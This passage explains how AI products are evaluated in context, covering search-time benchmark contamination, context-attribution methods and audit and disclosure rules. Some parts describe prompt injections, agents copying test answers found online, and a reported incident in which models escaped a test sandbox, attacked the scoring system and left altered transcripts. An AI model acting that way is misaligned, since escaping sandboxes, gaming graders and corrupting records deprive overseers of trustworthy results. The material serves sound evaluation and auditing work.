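ChatGPT and Gemini began repeating Thomas Germain's hot-dog claim without any change to their weights. Someone who tested the two models with search turned off would have seen no difference after he published his page. A score for a model on its own is therefore a poor guide to how a product behaves, because the product also has a system prompt and may have search, tools, memory and filters.

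### One set of weights, several scores

Developers usually publish a system card, a report on their tests, with each new model. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 gives results for the same weights in different set-ups. In one test, Anthropic sent its models harmful requests in seven languages and counted how often they avoided helping:

| Model | No system prompt | With the system prompt of the Claude app |
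|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 94.67% | 99.53% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 96.34% | 98.54% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 96.67% | 99.20% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 96.94% | 99.54% |

Without a system prompt, Fable 5.1 came last. With one, its failure rate fell from 5.33% to 0.47%, almost level with the best. The results without a system prompt would mislead someone choosing a model to use in the app, but they are more relevant to a company that builds its own product and writes its own instructions. The system prompt also had a small drawback, since Fable 5.1 refused 0.34% of harmless requests with it and none without it.

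Tools can make a much larger difference. On Chartography, a test of reading specialised charts, Fable 5.1 scored 42.6% without tools and 86.2% when it could crop the image and run code.

Filters also affect test results. Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 have identical weights, but Fable has stricter safeguards. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, a set of engineering and science tasks, Fable scored 55.8% and Mythos 60.9%. A product may also answer some prompts with a different model. *Claude’s Benchmark Problems* describes how Anthropic's own apps sent flagged prompts for Claude Fable 5 to the weaker Claude Opus 4.8. Claude Code recorded the switch in a separate log entry rather than in the answer, so testers had to search the logs to find out which model had answered.

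### A test with four arms

Comparing a product with and without its documents shows whether they help, but not why. Suppose that the tile wholesaler writes 200 questions about its policies, some of which a model could guess from common business practice. It puts each question to its chatbot four times, keeping the system prompt and settings the same:

1. **No context.** The chatbot receives only the question.
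2. **Relevant context.** It also receives the memo that answers the question.
3. **Irrelevant context.** It receives a memo of the same length and layout about something else, such as parking.
4. **Misleading context.** It receives the relevant memo with the correct answer replaced by a wrong one that the tester chose in advance.

Here are some invented results:

| Arm | Correct answer | The chosen wrong answer | Other answer or none |
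|---|---|---|---|
| No context | 30% | 2% | 68% |
| Relevant | 85% | 1% | 14% |
| Irrelevant | 25% | 2% | 73% |
| Misleading | 12% | 75% | 13% |

The total benefit of the relevant memo is 85 − 30 = 55 percentage points. The irrelevant arm divides this into two parts:

(relevant − none) = (relevant − irrelevant) + (irrelevant − none)

55 = 60 + (−5)

The content of the memo is worth 60 points, and the presence of extra text costs 5.

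Accuracy alone would hide most of the harm from the misleading memo. It is only 13 points lower than with the irrelevant memo, because the chatbot got most of these questions wrong anyway. But the rate at which the chatbot gives the chosen wrong answer rises from 2% to 75%, so it usually follows the memo. The tester can also check only the questions that the chatbot answered correctly without context, to see how often a false memo overrides a correct answer.

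Small differences may be due to chance. Suppose the 5-point drop with the irrelevant memo came from 20 questions that went from right to wrong and 10 that went from wrong to right. The standard error of the difference is about √(20 + 10) / 200, or 2.7 percentage points. The drop is less than twice that, so the company would need more questions to be confident that irrelevant text does any harm.

The irrelevant text must not contain clues, as the supposedly uninformative filler in *RAGStress* probably did. The company should also test the chatbot with its own search. If it then scores 65% instead of 85%, the search lowers its score by 20 points, either by missing the right memo or by returning distracting ones with it. The same test conditions can be used for harmful requests, counting refusals instead of correct answers, since even harmless passages made some models refuse less.

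### What system cards test

Recent system cards include tests of models with search and tools switched on. Anthropic ran Humanity's Last Exam (HLE), a set of 2,500 very difficult questions, both with and without web search and code execution. OpenAI tested GPT-6 Astra in browsing and workplace settings against one kind of hostile context, prompt injections, which are instructions planted in a page or file to take control of a model. It found Astra significantly more robust to them than GPT-5.6 Sol.

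These tests still differ from the products. Anthropic's harmful-request test used a nearly final version of the app's system prompt and left out the additional safeguards that run in production. The comparisons with and without tools also lack an equivalent of the irrelevant arm, so they don't show how much of a gain comes from the tools' output rather than the extra steps.

Other published evaluations are often less complete. Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato (2026), in *Benchmark Contamination*, examined 41 documents, about half released by seven organisations and the rest evaluation papers. Only 13% reported how much effort the testers put into getting the best performance from the model. This figure is approximate because the people who classified the documents often disagreed about when a category applied.

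### Agents that find the answers during the test

An agent tested with live search may find the test itself. Han, Mankikar and colleagues (2025), in *Search-Time Data Contamination*, checked whether the pages retrieved by three Perplexity search agents included a copy of the test on Hugging Face, a website where researchers share datasets. This happened for about 3.4% of questions in HLE, 1.0–1.2% in SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, and 1.9–4.2% in GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. In one case an agent worked out its own answer, found a different one in the dataset and gave that instead.

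On HLE, one agent was 20 percentage points more accurate on the affected questions than on the rest. Those questions might have been easier, so the researchers blocked Hugging Face and asked the same questions again. Accuracy fell by about 15%. Even a 15-point drop on 3.4% of the questions would change the total score by only 0.5 points, though that could still matter for a close ranking. Agents from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI almost never retrieved a Hugging Face page, possibly because their tools could not read the site's dataset previews.

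A link to a dataset doesn't prove that the agent saw the answer. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents*, therefore checked whether the retrieved text contained the answer itself. They ran Tongyi Deep Research, an agent from Alibaba, on six sets of medical questions and recorded its tentative answers at each step:

| Test | Questions | Share for which the agent found the answer | Correct just before | Correct just after |
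|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedMCQA | 2,089 | 24.3% | 19% | 79% |
| MMLU, medical | 544 | 7.7% | 18% | 82% |
| Medbullets | 298 | 3.0% | 0% | 80% |
| MedQA | 1,273 | 2.7% | 8% | 90% |
| HLE, medical | 149 | 2.0% | 20% | 100% |
| MedXpertQA | 2,450 | 0.9% | 8% | 48% |

The "before" figures are too low because the researchers counted a step without a tentative answer as wrong, but the jump is still large. Pages that only mentioned the test, or repeated the question without its answer, did not consistently help.

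Wang and colleagues say that contamination raised scores by up to 4%, with the largest effect on HLE. This matches the gap between the agent's HLE score overall (24.8%) and on questions where the search returned no suspicious links (20.8%). But the agent found the actual answer to only three of the 149 questions, which could add at most 2 points. The rest of the gap may reflect differences between the questions, or leaks that the detector missed.

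A system can find many test answers online without raising its score much. Google's Gemini Deep Research visited pages containing both the question and the answer for 60 of 100 MedQA questions. It scored 97% without search, which left little room to improve, and 99% with search.

In the system card for Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic corrected its scores on BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure facts online, after an improved check flagged answers reached in unintended ways. The check flagged 11 answers from a team of agents. When Anthropic blocked the leaks and reran those questions, the team still answered eight correctly, and its score fell only from 86.81% to 86.57%. For a single agent, Anthropic marked three flagged answers wrong without rerunning the questions, which may have been slightly too harsh.

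### The limits of blocking

Anthropic blocked more than 70 websites and individual pages when it tested Fable 5.1 on HLE. The list includes nine addresses for Hugging Face and its mirrors, seven for a web archive, a translation service that can display other sites, and several social media posts. Anthropic also stopped the model from opening addresses it had made up. In internal tests, a model could use such addresses to run its own code on outside websites and make arbitrary web requests.

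A blocklist can only contain copies of a test that someone has already found. Han and colleagues note that access restrictions on a dataset fail once someone with access uploads it elsewhere. Some uploaders had removed the canary string, a unique piece of text that helps developers detect a test and leave it out of training data. Blocking can also remove useful pages, which makes the test less like the product.

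The same study shows how hard it is to tell how much leakage remains after a site is blocked. Turning search off reduced one agent's HLE score by about two-thirds, while blocking Hugging Face had a modest effect. The remaining benefit of search could come from legitimate research or from leaks on other sites. Restricting the search to pages published before the test also lowered scores, but this may not be due to leaks alone, since newer pages may also contain useful information. The date filter can also miss pages with no recorded date.

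Testers therefore also need to check what the agent read. Anthropic had another model review every HLE transcript and marked an answer wrong when it could confirm that the agent had taken it from a page about the test. *Agent2World* (2025) reports a simpler check on 50 tasks, which found no ten-word sequence that appeared in both the retrieved pages and the reference answers. Such a check finds copied text but not paraphrases.

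Transcripts can also be unreliable. Angulo and colleagues describe an incident in July 2026 in which models escaped from the isolated environment of a cybersecurity test and broke into outside systems. OpenAI, which ran the test, at first said that the models had reached an answer key, while independent investigators concluded that the attack was aimed at the scoring system. The transcripts had been altered. This was a single case in which safety settings had been deliberately relaxed, but it shows that testers may need a monitoring system that the model cannot access.

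### How contaminated training data differs

"Contamination" traditionally means that test questions were in the training data. *An Open Source Data Contamination Report for Large Language Models* (2023) found overlap of 1% to 47% across six multiple-choice tests. Overlap was generally associated with higher accuracy on ARC and HellaSwag, but made little difference on MMLU. This fits the earlier evidence that a model cannot always use a text it was trained on, whereas an answer in the context usually has an immediate effect.

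Contamination in training and contamination during a search also need different remedies. A test written after the model's training cutoff cannot have been in its training data, but an agent can find it once it is online. Keeping the questions private prevents both problems for as long as they stay private. Angulo and colleagues point out that contamination during a search happens in a particular run of a particular system, so the makers of a test cannot certify in advance that it won't occur. Each tester has to check for it and report the result with the score.

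A tester may not know whether a model's training data included the test material. Anthropic tested Mythos 5.1 on mathematics problems from research abstracts posted in June 2026, the month of the model's training cutoff. Anthropic said that some of those abstracts might have been in the training data and that it had not checked.

### CL-bench

A test can avoid live search by putting all the necessary material in the prompt. Dou and colleagues did this in CL-bench, published in February 2026. Experts wrote 500 contexts, spending about 20 hours on each context and its tasks. The prompts average 10,400 tokens and reach 65,000. About half the tasks depend on the solutions to earlier ones.

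One context contains the manual for a fictional drone delivery system. The user wants to send hazardous material in gusting wind and asks the model to bypass the safety checks with a command that doesn't exist. Gemini 3 Pro correctly rejected the command, but the alternative it offered left out the airspace request that the manual required and didn't fill in the drone's number or destination.

Tasks have an average of 16.6 yes-or-no criteria, and a model solves a task only if it meets all of them. This partly explains why the first ten models scored low, with GPT-5.1 the highest at 23.7%. A model with a low score can still have met many of the criteria. Wizwand's *Agentic Long-context Reasoning on CL-bench (test)*, a page that collects published results, lists a system that met 63.4% of the criteria but solved 26% of the tasks.

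The models did worst when they had to discover a rule from data, solving 11.8% of those tasks on average. They did better when the context stated the rule. Newer models did not always do better, as GPT-5.2 scored 18.1%. Each model ignored relevant material in more than half of its failures and misused material in at least 60%, and many answers had both faults.

CL-bench covers two of the four arms, relevant context and no context. Some of its contexts contradict what a model learned in training, but it has no arm with irrelevant or deliberately false material.

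There is little public information on current scores. Epoch AI's *CL-bench* page tracks the official leaderboard. The highest overall score listed on Wizwand's *CL-Bench* page is 25.8%, from around June 2026. That score predates Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, so it probably understates what the best models can do now.

The software around a model may also affect its score. Wizwand lists six systems built on GPT-5-mini, with scores from 12% to 26%. All six scores are even whole numbers, as they would be in a test of 50 tasks, so the highest and lowest scores may differ by only seven tasks. *Agentic Context Learning with Self-Discovered Specification* (2026) reports that twelve existing methods gave only limited gains over putting the full context in the prompt.

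### Why results expire

A product's test score can go out of date even when the model's weights stay the same. The company can rewrite the system prompt, search engines add and drop pages, and memory files grow with use. The update that brought back Grok's old instructions was active for only 16 hours, and a test on the previous day would have missed its effects.

The grading can change too. DRACO, a test of research reports, originally used Gemini 3 Pro as its judge. That model is no longer available, so Anthropic used Claude Opus 4.6. DRACO's developers had found that changing the judge can shift scores by 10 to 25 points, although the systems' ranking stays the same. Anthropic therefore warns against comparing its scores directly with the original ones.

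To make a result repeatable, a tester should save the exact version of everything that could affect it: the model, its reasoning setting, the system prompt, the tools, the memory file, the document collection and the judge. The record of each run should include the date, the searches, the full text of the pages retrieved, any blocked sources and which model produced each answer. Testers outside the company that runs a chatbot usually can't freeze its system prompt or search index, but they can keep the record and repeat the test later.

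Running each question several times shows how much the answers vary by chance, but it doesn't make up for having too few questions. On a set of 70 science tasks, Anthropic found that a model typically solved a given task either at least 80% of the time or at most 20%, so most of the uncertainty came from the choice of tasks.

Memory needs a different kind of test, because a product may behave differently after months of use. A tester can run the product with an empty memory and with a copy of a well-used one, then compare the results. Snorkel AI's *Continual Learning Bench* instead gives systems 301 tasks in six sequences and measures whether they improve with experience.

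A frozen test would never detect an attack like Germain's, because a saved copy of the web doesn't contain false pages published after it was saved. Saved search results also cover only the searches that the old system made, and a new model may search for something else. A company therefore needs both a frozen test to compare versions and a live one to find new problems.

The two can also be used together. Suppose the wholesaler's chatbot scored 78% in March and 66% in September, with the same weights. The company first reruns the saved March set-up, which still scores 78%, so neither the questions nor the grading explains the fall. It then replaces one part of that set-up at a time. The score is 77% with the September system prompt and 67% with the September documents. Most of the fall therefore comes from the documents, and the company can start looking for the ones responsible.

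## Tracing an answer to the context that produced it

When the wholesaler's score fell, replacing one part of the system at a time showed that the documents were mostly responsible. An auditor often needs to explain a single answer, such as why the chatbot told one customer that a refund needed no receipt, or whether a newspaper's article shaped what the model wrote. Context attribution estimates how much each part of the context contributed to an answer.

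### Deleting random subsets

The leave-one-out method, which deletes one passage at a time, needs a run of the model for every passage and gives no credit to duplicates. Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues (2024), in *ContextCite*, delete random subsets instead:

1. Split the context into sources, usually sentences, and save the model's original answer.
2. Choose a random subset of the sources, including each one with a probability of one half.
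3. Run the model on that subset and record the probability *p* that it gives to the original answer. The model doesn't write a new one.
4. Convert *p* to log-odds, log(*p* / (1 − *p*)). A probability has to stay between 0 and 1, while log-odds can take any value, which suits a linear model better.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 a few dozen times with new subsets, and fit a linear model to the results:

log-odds of the answer ≈ *b* + *w*₁*v*₁ + *w*₂*v*₂ + … + *w*_d*v*_d

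Here *vᵢ* is 1 if the subset includes source *i* and 0 if it doesn't. The weight *wᵢ* is the source's score. The fitting method, LASSO, penalises large weights and sets many of them to exactly zero. This reduces the number of runs needed, because a statement usually depends on only a few sources. For one answer about the weather in Antarctica, 32 runs were enough for a context of 98 sentences.

Cohen-Wang and colleagues tested ContextCite on Llama-3-8B and Phi-3-mini. With 32 runs, its scores predicted the effects of deleting parts of the context at least as well as scores from simpler methods did. One of these, adding up attention weights, worked almost as well for Llama but poorly for Phi. When the researchers planted an instruction designed to take over the answer, ContextCite gave it the highest score more than 95% of the time.

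### Two passages with the same fact

In this invented example, the wholesaler's chatbot retrieves the refund memo, a staff newsletter that repeats it, and a notice about parking. The chatbot gives "Ines Novak" a probability of 0.90 if either the memo or the newsletter is in its context, and 0.01 if neither is. The parking notice makes no difference, so the table leaves it out.

| Passages in the prompt | Probability of "Ines Novak" | Log-odds | Log-odds predicted by the linear model |
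|---|---|---|---|
| Memo and newsletter | 0.90 | 2.2 | 3.9 |
| Memo only | 0.90 | 2.2 | 0.5 |
| Newsletter only | 0.90 | 2.2 | 0.5 |
| Neither | 0.01 | −4.6 | −2.9 |

Leave-one-out gives the memo the same score as the parking notice: zero.

The linear model does better. Without the LASSO penalty, which would shrink the scores slightly, the memo's weight is the average log-odds with the memo minus the average without it:

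2.2 − (2.2 − 4.6) / 2 = 3.4

The newsletter also gets 3.4 and the parking notice gets 0. The model's predictions are still wrong by 1.7 in every row, because a sum of separate effects cannot represent "either one is enough".

The Shapley value, a method from game theory, divides the credit in the same way. It averages what a passage adds over every order in which the passages could enter the prompt. The memo adds 6.8 if it comes before the newsletter and nothing if it comes after, so its average is 3.4. A positive Shapley value therefore doesn't show that a source was needed, as *Quantifying Model Uniqueness in Heterogeneous AI Ecosystems* (2026) points out in a similar two-source example. An exact calculation requires running the model on every subset of the passages, which is over a million runs for 20 passages.

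RISE, a method in *Context Dependence and Reliability in Autoregressive Language Models* (2026), credits a passage only with what the rest of the context cannot supply. That would suit a company that wants to shorten its prompts, but one that shares revenue among publishers might prefer to split the credit among passages that supply the same information.

An auditor can also delete suspected duplicates together and test each passage alone. In the example, the memo alone gives a probability of 0.90 and the parking notice alone gives 0.01. With 20 passages, testing each one alone takes 20 runs and deleting every pair takes 190.

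These scores all depend on one chosen answer. Chlon and Huang also propose a measure that compares the model's whole prediction with and without a part *G* of the context, where *R* is the rest:

KL[ *p*(· | *R* and *G*) ‖ *p*(· | *R*) ]

If the only possible answers are "Ines Novak" and "someone else", deleting the memo and the newsletter together gives 5.5 bits. The auditor doesn't need to know which answer is correct.

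### How often documents repeat a fact

Real documents often state the same fact in more than one place. *One Fact, Many Places* (Yuan, Yao and colleagues, 2026) examined questions about long documents with charts and tables. In a test sample from one benchmark, 19.5% of the questions relied on a fact that also appeared outside the evidence the benchmark listed. In financial reports the proportion was about half.

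They then took questions that models had answered correctly and covered up the evidence, though a copy of the fact always remained elsewhere in the input.

| Model | Correct answers tested | Still correct with the listed evidence covered | Still correct with every known copy covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 29 | 86% | 31% |
| InternVL3-8B | 26 | 77% | 31% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 32 | 94% | 53% |
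| Qwen3-4B (text only) | 25 | 76% | 20% |

The samples are small and the researchers selected them for this purpose, but the difference is large for every model. Some answers persisted even in the second test because the fact was still visible in a figure or logo.

ContextCite behaved much as it does in the refund example. When a copy was present, the listed passage received about a third of its usual score, while all the copies together received about as much as a single passage normally does. Yuan and colleagues also had a model search for copies. It missed nearly half of the pages that contained them, but covering the copies it found had 78% of the effect of covering every known copy.

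Deleting every copy of a fact from the context shows that the answer depends on that fact, but no pattern of deletions can show which copy the model used. If three newspapers report the same event and a chatbot retrieves all three articles, each newspaper may be unable to prove that its article was the source.

### Cheaper methods

ContextCite needs dozens of extra runs for each answer, which is too much computation for a busy chatbot to do every time. *AttriBoT* (2024) speeds up leave-one-out by reusing earlier computation, testing large sections before single sentences, and using a smaller model as a stand-in. Smaller stand-ins produce scores that match the real model's less closely.

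Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry (2025), in *Learning to Attribute with Attention*, avoid new deletions altogether. Their method, AT2, calculates a passage's score from the model's attention heads:

score = Σ_h θ_h · *a_h*

*a_h* is the attention from head *h* to the passage while the model writes the answer, and θ_h sets how much that head counts. The researchers learn the θ_h values once for each model by deleting random parts of many example prompts and measuring the effects. Scoring a new answer then needs only the attention weights, which the model has already computed. AT2 was about as accurate as methods that delete text for every answer and several times more efficient. But it needs access to the model's internals, which outsiders don't have for most commercial chatbots.

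In November 2026, Liaw, Mehta and colleagues (2026), in *Sketching Language Models for Context Attribution*, proved that the number of runs for leave-one-out need not grow with the length of the prompt. Their method reduces the model's attention to many passages at once by random amounts, and uses derivatives to work out each passage's separate effect. For an allowed error of ε, the number of runs grows in proportion to:

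√log(1/ε) / ε

Halving the allowed error slightly more than doubles the number of runs needed, whether the prompt has a hundred passages or a hundred thousand. The researchers also proved that no method using the same kind of run can do fundamentally better. The guarantee assumes that complicated interactions between passages have small effects. Each run also takes more computation than an ordinary one.

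So far they have tried the method on one question with twelve passages, using a one-billion-parameter model. They acknowledge that deleting each passage in turn might be faster at that size. The method also estimates leave-one-out values, so it would still give the memo and the newsletter a score of zero.

### Answers written in several steps

Suppose the chatbot replies, "Ines Novak approves this refund. Please email Ms Novak." To score the second sentence, ContextCite keeps the first one in place. Deleting the memo then hardly affects the second sentence, because the model can copy the name from the first. The memo's low score correctly measures its direct influence, but it doesn't show where the name came from. *The Attribution Contract for Generative Language Models* (2026) warns against this "self-attribution fallacy", in which someone asks about the prompt and accepts the model's own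 earlier words as the explanation.

The auditor can avoid the problem by scoring the reply as a whole. Another option is CAGE, from *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs* (2025), which maps how each piece of generated text depends on the prompt and on earlier generated text. It then combines the influence along every path, such as the path from the memo through the first sentence to the second. This is especially useful for models that write long reasoning before they answer.

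Answers from agents are even harder to trace. A web page may affect an agent's answer only by leading it to its next search. Deleting that page from the final prompt would change little, even though the agent would never have found the decisive document without it. To test the page's effect, the auditor has to rerun the agent without it from the point where the agent found it, using a saved copy of the web.

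### When the model already knew the answer

Trained knowledge acts like another copy of a passage, one the auditor cannot delete. Trinh, Zhu and Szyller (2026), in *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows*, tested this by fine-tuning three models on a collection of cybersecurity texts. They then asked the models questions with six passages in the prompt, three from that collection and three from texts the models had not trained on.

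The table compares four attribution methods. TracLLM searches long contexts for influential passages, and TokenShapley works from the model's hidden states. The first results column shows how well the scores predicted the effects of random deletions on three general datasets. The second shows how closely the ranking of passages before fine-tuning matched the ranking afterwards on the cybersecurity questions. A value of 1 is perfect in both columns.

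| Method | Predicting deletions | Same ranking after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| ContextCite | 0.77–0.97 | 0.39–0.56 |
| AttriBoT | 0.75–0.94 | 0.34–0.47 |
| TracLLM | 0.64–0.82 | 0.34–0.37 |
| TokenShapley | 0.11–0.56 | 0.42–0.46 |

The measure in the first column favours ContextCite because ContextCite fits its scores to this kind of deletion. TracLLM usually came first when Trinh and colleagues tested whether the top passages were enough to produce a correct answer and whether removing them made the answer worse.

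They regard the changed rankings as a failure, because a passage that supports an answer should keep its score. But if the model has already learned the fact, deleting the passage affects the answer less, so a lower score can accurately measure the passage's causal effect. A low score does not prove that the passage is irrelevant.

Trinh and colleagues also adapted the scores to classify each passage as new to the model or already in its training data. The best result was 52% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing. A simpler check is to run the model without any passages.

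Finding out which training documents put an answer in the weights is much harder, because a proper test requires retraining the model. Liaw and colleagues describe a 2026 method by Gunn that estimates the effects of many different removals at once. The number of training runs it needs grows only slowly with the number of removals, but even a few runs would be very expensive for a large model. Outsiders also usually have no access to the training data. This is one reason the dispute over the Pravda network's effect on training remains unsettled.

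### Printed citations

Many chatbots print links next to their statements. A linked page may support the statement, and it may also have caused the model to make it. *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (2024) calls the first property correctness and the second faithfulness. In its example, a model writes that Berlin is the capital of Germany, a fact it learned in training, and then searches for a document to cite. The citation is correct but not faithful if the document confirms the fact, and neither correct nor faithful if the document merely mentions Berlin.

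Unfaithful citations are fairly common. Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, found that about one citation in seven was unfaithful on questions based on Wikipedia. They also tested three search agents that developers had trained from the same model by rewarding correct answers. The agents gave unfaithful citations about as often as the original model, and one was slightly worse. This makes sense, because the reward for a correct answer doesn't depend on what the model cites.

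A benchmark can also mark a good citation as wrong. Yuan and colleagues rescored 91 published sets of answers and found that 11.4% of the citations marked wrong pointed to another passage that stated the same fact.

A reader checking a claim needs only a page that supports it, even if the model never used that page. An auditor investigating a mistake needs the page that caused it, which may not support the answer at all. If the chatbot misread last year's policy, a search for supporting text would find nothing, while ContextCite could identify the misread passage. Cohen-Wang and colleagues combined the two ideas by giving Llama-3-8B only the highest-scoring passages for its own answer and asking whether they supported it. Llama was considerably better at spotting its mistakes this way than when it had the whole context.

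### Records that an audit needs

All these methods start from the exact text the model read. The user's question and the printed links are not enough to reconstruct it, so the company has to keep much the same records of real conversations as a tester keeps for a repeatable test.

| Record | What an auditor can check with it |
|---|---|
| Full prompt, including system instructions and any summary of earlier messages | Whether an instruction or an earlier message shaped the answer |
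| Text of each retrieved passage as the model received it, with its source and the time | Whether the claim was there at that moment, even if someone has since edited or deleted the page |
| Search queries and ranked results, including those left out of the prompt | Whether the search missed the right document or ranked it too low |
| Tool calls and their results | Whether a wrong figure came from a tool |
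| Memory at the start of the session | Whether notes from earlier sessions contributed |
| Exact model version, settings and filters | Whether a rerun uses the same system |
| The answer and any reasoning before it | What the deletions should be measured against |

ContextCite measures the probability of the saved answer, so the auditor doesn't have to make the model produce the same words again. If the provider doesn't reveal probabilities, the auditor can run each version of the prompt many times and count how often the same claim appears. Neither method works once the provider has withdrawn the model.

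Such records are also a privacy risk because they contain whatever customers typed and whatever private files the system retrieved. If the wholesaler erases a former employee's file from its collection, copies may survive in thousands of saved prompts.

The company can limit this by deleting records after a few weeks unless someone disputes an answer. For its own documents, it can save a version number instead of the text, and keep old versions under the same access rules as the current ones. That doesn't work for web pages, which other people can change. A cryptographic hash, a short code calculated from a text, can prove that a copy of a page is genuine, but it can't restore a page that nobody kept. The company can also let an auditor run the deletion tests on the company's computers and take away only the scores. This protects the documents, but outsiders have to trust the auditor.

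### What disclosure rules cover

The European Union's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose AI models to publish a summary of their training content. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) explains that, because the law refers explicitly to "training", the mandatory sections do not cover data a model uses while operating, for example through retrieval-augmented generation, unless the model actively learns from it. A footnote acknowledges that such data may significantly influence a model's output and may matter to people exercising their legal rights. Providers may disclose it voluntarily.

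If a company never trained on a news article, its chatbot could therefore quote the article thousands of times a day without the article's website appearing in the summary. Even for training data, the summary is too general to trace an answer. Large providers must list the top 10% of the web domains they collected from, by amount of content, but they don't have to name individual works or reveal the exact mix of sources. The Commission says this balances transparency against trade secrets. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the Commission's AI Office has been able to enforce the duty since 2 August 2026, with fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Providers have until August 2027 to publish summaries for models released before August 2025.

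The United Kingdom has a rule that does cover material in a model's context, though it applies only to Google. In June 2026 the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) imposed its *Publisher Conduct Requirement* (2026), under which Google must let publishers withhold the content it collects for search from both training and "grounding", which means using content to write or check an answer. The choice covers AI features in search and separate products such as the Gemini assistant. Google must not lower a publisher's position in ordinary search results for opting out.

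Under the CMA's *The publisher conduct requirement* (2026), Google must also take reasonable steps to attribute content clearly and accurately in its AI search features, and explain how it selects content for attribution and monitors accuracy. Publishers receive figures for how often their content appears and how often users click on it, but these figures combine features such as AI Overviews and AI Mode. The CMA said it had not yet seen a convincing case for more detailed figures or a special complaints process for attribution. Publishers can keep their articles out of Google's AI answers, but the rule doesn't entitle them to see the prompt and retrieved passages behind a particular answer. The deadline for most of these duties was 3 December 2026, and Google has three more months to let publishers opt out page by page.

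### What outside evaluators can see

Some outside evaluators have more access than the public. In *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026), Anthropic announced that it had given six staff of METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, access similar to an employee's. In November, OpenAI announced agreements with METR and three other organisations, each with an agreed scope. Both companies can remove confidential information from the published results.

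Outside assessors with the same kind of access as employees could see records of real conversations if those employees can. At OpenAI, their access would depend on the agreed scope. But OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes outside assessments as a way to check claims about critical safety capabilities and safeguards, not as a way to investigate a customer's complaint.

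METR had more limited access for its June 2026 evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol. METR (2026) lists what OpenAI provided: two versions of the model, its unedited reasoning, a set-up guide for the Codex programming tool and answers to a questionnaire. METR worked under a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI had to approve its published account. METR could save every prompt in its own tests and delete parts of them to see how the model's answers changed. It could not do the same for an answer that a ChatGPT user had received the week before, because the list includes no records of users' conversations or the pages that ChatGPT retrieved for them.
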